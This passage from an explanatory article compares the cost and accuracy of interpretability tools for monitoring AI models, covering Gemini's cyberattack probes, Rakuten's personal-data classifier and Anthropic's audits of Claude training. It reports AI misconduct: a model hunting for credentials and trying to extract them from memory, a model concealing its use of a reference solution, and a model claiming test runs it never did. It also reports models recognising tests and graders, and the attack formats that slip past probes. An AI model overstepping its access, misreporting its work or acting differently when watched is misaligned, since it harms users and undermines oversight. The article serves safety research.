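Lee's 85 prompts would cost little to analyze with any method. An AI company that checks every request to a chatbot, or every transcript from a training run, must also consider each method's cost and decide which mistakes it can tolerate. Several companies have described their choices since 2025, but they have measured only some of the benefits they report.

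### What each method costs

Google's Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion parameters and performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token. Its activations have 2,304 coordinates, so a linear probe adds 2,304 multiplications per token, about a millionth of the model's own total. Most of a probe's expense comes from the labeled data.

PCA runs once on cached activations. For a million activations from this model, computing the covariance matrix takes about 5 trillion multiplications, roughly as many as running the model on 2,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, the activations take up 4.6 gigabytes.

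Training an SAE takes far more computation. One with 16,384 latents for the same model has about 75 million weights, and each weight is used in roughly three multiplications per training token. Training on 4 billion tokens takes about 170,000 times as many multiplications as the PCA. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The team trained each one on between 4 and 16 billion tokens and saved roughly 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations.

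Using a finished SAE is much cheaper. Computing all 16,384 latents adds about 1.5% to the model's own work. In a ReLU SAE each latent is a separate calculation, so watching a single latent costs about as much as running a single probe. (A TopK SAE has to compute every latent to find the largest.)

Researchers who study an open model can often download a dictionary and avoid the cost of training one. A company with a private model has to train its own dictionary, and may need another when further training gives the model new concepts.

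### Probes for cyberattacks in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. Detection is hard because people who defend computer systems ask similar but harmless questions, such as how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A second language model could read every prompt instead, but one of comparable ability might double the cost of serving users.

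The simplest probe in the study gives each token a linear score and averages the scores. It fails when a short harmful request sits inside a very long prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 3 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is 1, so the probe flags it. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and at that length the average would be −0.9998.

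Taking the highest score instead of the average preserves the signal but gives harmless text many more chances to trigger the probe. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 positions would cause at least one.

The probe that the team selected is a compromise. A small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe then gives each token a score $s_j$ and a weight $a_j$, averages the scores within every window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. With a single set of weights, this is

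$$\text{score}=\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j\,s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j}.$$

The team trained most probes only on short prompts and tested them on nine kinds of data. The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long code | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
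|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

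Neither linear probe could handle long prompts. One missed almost every attack, and the other flagged more than an eighth of harmless code. The selected probe avoided both problems, but it is a small nonlinear network, so its success is better evidence for starting with cheap probes than for the idea that a single direction is enough. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it this way raised the training cost 22-fold.

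Other changes in format remained difficult. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%. The probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story, and Flash missed 21%. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%.

The probe's overall error was comparable to that of the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent the rest to Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than that of either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

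According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. But the error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how well the deployed probes work. None of the classifiers in the main comparison used an SAE.

### An SAE classifier at Rakuten

The best-known commercial use of an SAE for monitoring is at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Users of its AI agent sometimes type names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, and Rakuten wanted to filter these out before processing the messages further. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes the system in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), co-written with Rakuten employees.

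The classifier runs each message through a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and labels every token. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on the model's layer 12, using English and Japanese text. To protect users' privacy, it trained the classifiers only on invented messages, so they had to work on real messages unlike those in their training data.

On the real messages, a classifier that used SAE latents found more of the personal data than classifiers that used raw activations, including attention probes. Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team found the opposite. Goodfire suggests possible reasons for the difference: the shift from invented to real messages may be larger than those in earlier tests, the SAE has fewer latents relative to the size of the activation, the task concerns single tokens, and much of the text is Japanese. The last reason has some support, because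 in a separate test on data like the training set, the SAE classifier was better on Japanese and mixed text but not on English alone.

However, a smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE classifier at finding the exact boundaries of personal data, and did better when finding at least half of an item counted as a success. Goodfire's argument for the SAE is that a company can reuse one dictionary for many classifiers and inspect the latents each one relies on. The reported experiments cover only personal data, and Goodfire says the latents were easy to interpret but doesn't give the results.

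Goodfire reports that its SAE classifier costs a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, at comparable accuracy. It notes that probes on raw activations save as much, because most of the saving comes from using a small model. The savings are therefore not a reason to choose SAEs over probes. Prompting the same small Llama model to find the data gave an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE classifier.

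Goodfire has an interest in a good result, and outsiders can't repeat the main test because it used private messages. Goodfire advertises savings of 15 to 500 times on its sales page but gives a range of 10 to 500 in its research post. It does report in the post that a fine-tuned competitor performed strongly. The notes to a podcast with two Goodfire employees, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, also list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. Rakuten's decision to deploy the system shows that an SAE classifier can be good enough for a real product, but it is weaker evidence that the SAE was necessary.

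### Monitoring the training of Claude

Anthropic has published the most detail about using these tools to audit models. It reported in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that it had experimented with SAE latents and other interpretability methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used the SAE to monitor transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior.

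An automated pipeline produced contrasting examples for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). The team used these examples to select latents for each concept, then flagged any transcript in which a latent's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those with an innocent explanation, such as a fictional character's deception, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

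In one case, a latent labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when Mythos Preview emptied some files that it couldn't delete because a bug in the training task had left it without a deletion tool. Anthropic worried that rewarding such workarounds could teach the model to ignore restrictions. The published examples show that the pipeline can find real problems, but not how many it misses.

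This monitoring looked for known concepts, and the contrasting examples could just as well have been used to train probes. By June 2026, Anthropic was using probes for this job. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested. Anthropic ran them on every transcript during most of the later stages of training, while the earlier pipeline had only sampled transcripts. The switch fits the benchmark results, but it isn't a direct comparison of the methods, because Anthropic applied the two pipelines to different models.

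The probes sometimes found problems they weren't designed to detect. For example, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 found the reference solution in a project's history and used it without telling the user. A high probe score is therefore a reason to read the transcript, but the transcript may not show what the probe is named for.

### Risky actions and a misleading label

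Anthropic also used its tools to study why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions. In one session, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change. The model lacked the credentials, so it searched the system for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. During the search, SAE latents for security risks, "unsafe and risky code" and persisting after failure were active. These activations suggested that the model represented its actions as risky, which was not clear from its written output.

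The team then steered the model with the "unsafe and risky code" latent. Both amplifying and suppressing the latent reduced the search, which would not be expected if the latent simply caused it. Suppression led the model to work on the task by ordinary means, while amplification often made it stop and refuse to continue because the task was unsafe. In some other cases, moderate amplification made bad actions more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusals.

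Anthropic thinks such latents represent both the idea of a forbidden action and disapproval of it. As evidence, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this latent's direction were all negative and intense, though the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13. Whether or not this explanation is right, the latent's label was accurate enough to describe the situation but not to predict the effect of an intervention.

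Directions from contrasting texts were more useful for changing behavior. The team cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and let the model continue while steering it with SAE latents or with vectors for emotions and personality traits. Three groups of directions had reliable effects. Vectors for calm emotions such as "peaceful" led to less deliberation and more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for traits such as "cautious" and "analytical".

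The team tried to find which part of training had caused the bad behavior, but had difficulty tracing the change to particular latents. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples that had rewarded very similar actions.

### Detecting when a model suspects a test

Anthropic built a difference-in-means probe for evaluation awareness from prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that described the same situation without calling it a test. It found this probe "somewhat noisy". The probe agreed only weakly with a newer tool called an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in words.

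The team counted signs of awareness in either the verbalizer's descriptions or the model's own text. It found them in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated tests, mostly with no mention in the text, and in about 0.3% of turns from ordinary use inside the company. Neither the probe's results nor the verbalizer's can be checked against a known answer. Anthropic was most confident in the transcripts that both flagged.

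As with Sonnet 4.5, the team used contrasting prompts to find directions in Mythos Preview related to being tested or watched, then suppressed them. For comparison, it also steered the model along unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving. Suppressing the test-related directions made Mythos Preview mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, with the largest increase in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

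A related concern is grader awareness, in which a model in training adapts to whoever will score its work. To study this in a version of Mythos 5, Anthropic mainly used a natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions often mentioned graders in coding tasks even when the transcript did not. Because these descriptions can be false, Anthropic checked them against simple directions derived from pairs such as "The Assistant is writing code:" and a version that adds that the code will be graded. In the tasks where grader awareness was common, activations matched these directions better in transcripts whose descriptions mentioned graders.

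Anthropic could not measure grader awareness with SAEs at all. It suspects that its dictionaries lacked the relevant latents or that it failed to interpret them properly, and thinks more targeted training data might help. This failure also weakens an inference from the earlier audit. When Mythos Preview wrote a database query that accidentally revealed an answer it was not supposed to see, Anthropic took the absence of active suspicious latents as a sign that the mistake was genuine. If a dictionary can lack a latent for something as important as grader awareness, finding no suspicious latents active is weak evidence that a mistake was genuine.

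By September 2026, much of this work relied on verbal descriptions of activations. The findings in the model internals section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 come from an AI investigator that uses a natural language autoencoder, which produces such descriptions. For instance, an early version of the model told a user that one game strategy had won in its test runs, although it had not run any tests. According to the descriptions of its activations, the results were invented. Like an SAE, this approach can find concepts nobody listed in advance.

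### Whether to start with the simplest method

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team would spend less time on sparse autoencoder (SAE) research, mainly because of disappointing results on practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring unfamiliar data. Their argument was about how to spend limited research time, and they left open whether better dictionaries were possible.

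In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended more broadly that researchers choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and try the simplest method first. It advised turning to a more complex method only when the simple one falls short.

A linear probe on Gemini that averaged across tokens failed on long prompts. The failure suggested that averaging was the problem, so the probe's developers changed how it combined tokens. A feature dictionary would not by itself have solved this, because a classifier on its latents also has to combine information from hundreds of thousands of tokens.

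The main argument for SAEs, made by Peng and colleagues, is that they are for finding unknown concepts. Anthropic's work gives this some support, because its team added latents to its monitoring list after noticing them in individual transcripts. Goodfire argues instead that a dictionary can be reused after the one-time expense of training it, while every new probe needs its own labels. This argument was stronger when people had to write the labels. Anthropic now generates contrasting examples automatically, so an additional probe takes little extra work.

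Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, defended a more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. Gao argues that understanding a network's mechanisms in detail is most valuable when different explanations predict the same behavior. For example, a model might behave well because it has good aims or because it is hiding bad ones. Gao's recent research involves training networks with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to follow, so Gao is defending deep understanding more than SAEs.

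A related criticism is that judging methods by task scores rewards shallow understanding, because a method can use any cue that raises its score. A team that tested the averaged Gemini probe only on short prompts would have concluded that it worked fairly well. DeepMind's answer would be to test on harder data, which is how it discovered the problem. But that works only if researchers can build a test that resembles the situation they are worried about.

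Models that recognize tests are harder to audit. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. This is a strong reason to look inside a model instead of relying on its behavior in tests, but not yet a reason to prefer a dictionary. Anthropic's published audits used simple contrasting directions to intervene on test awareness, and the SAEs failed to measure the closely related awareness of graders.
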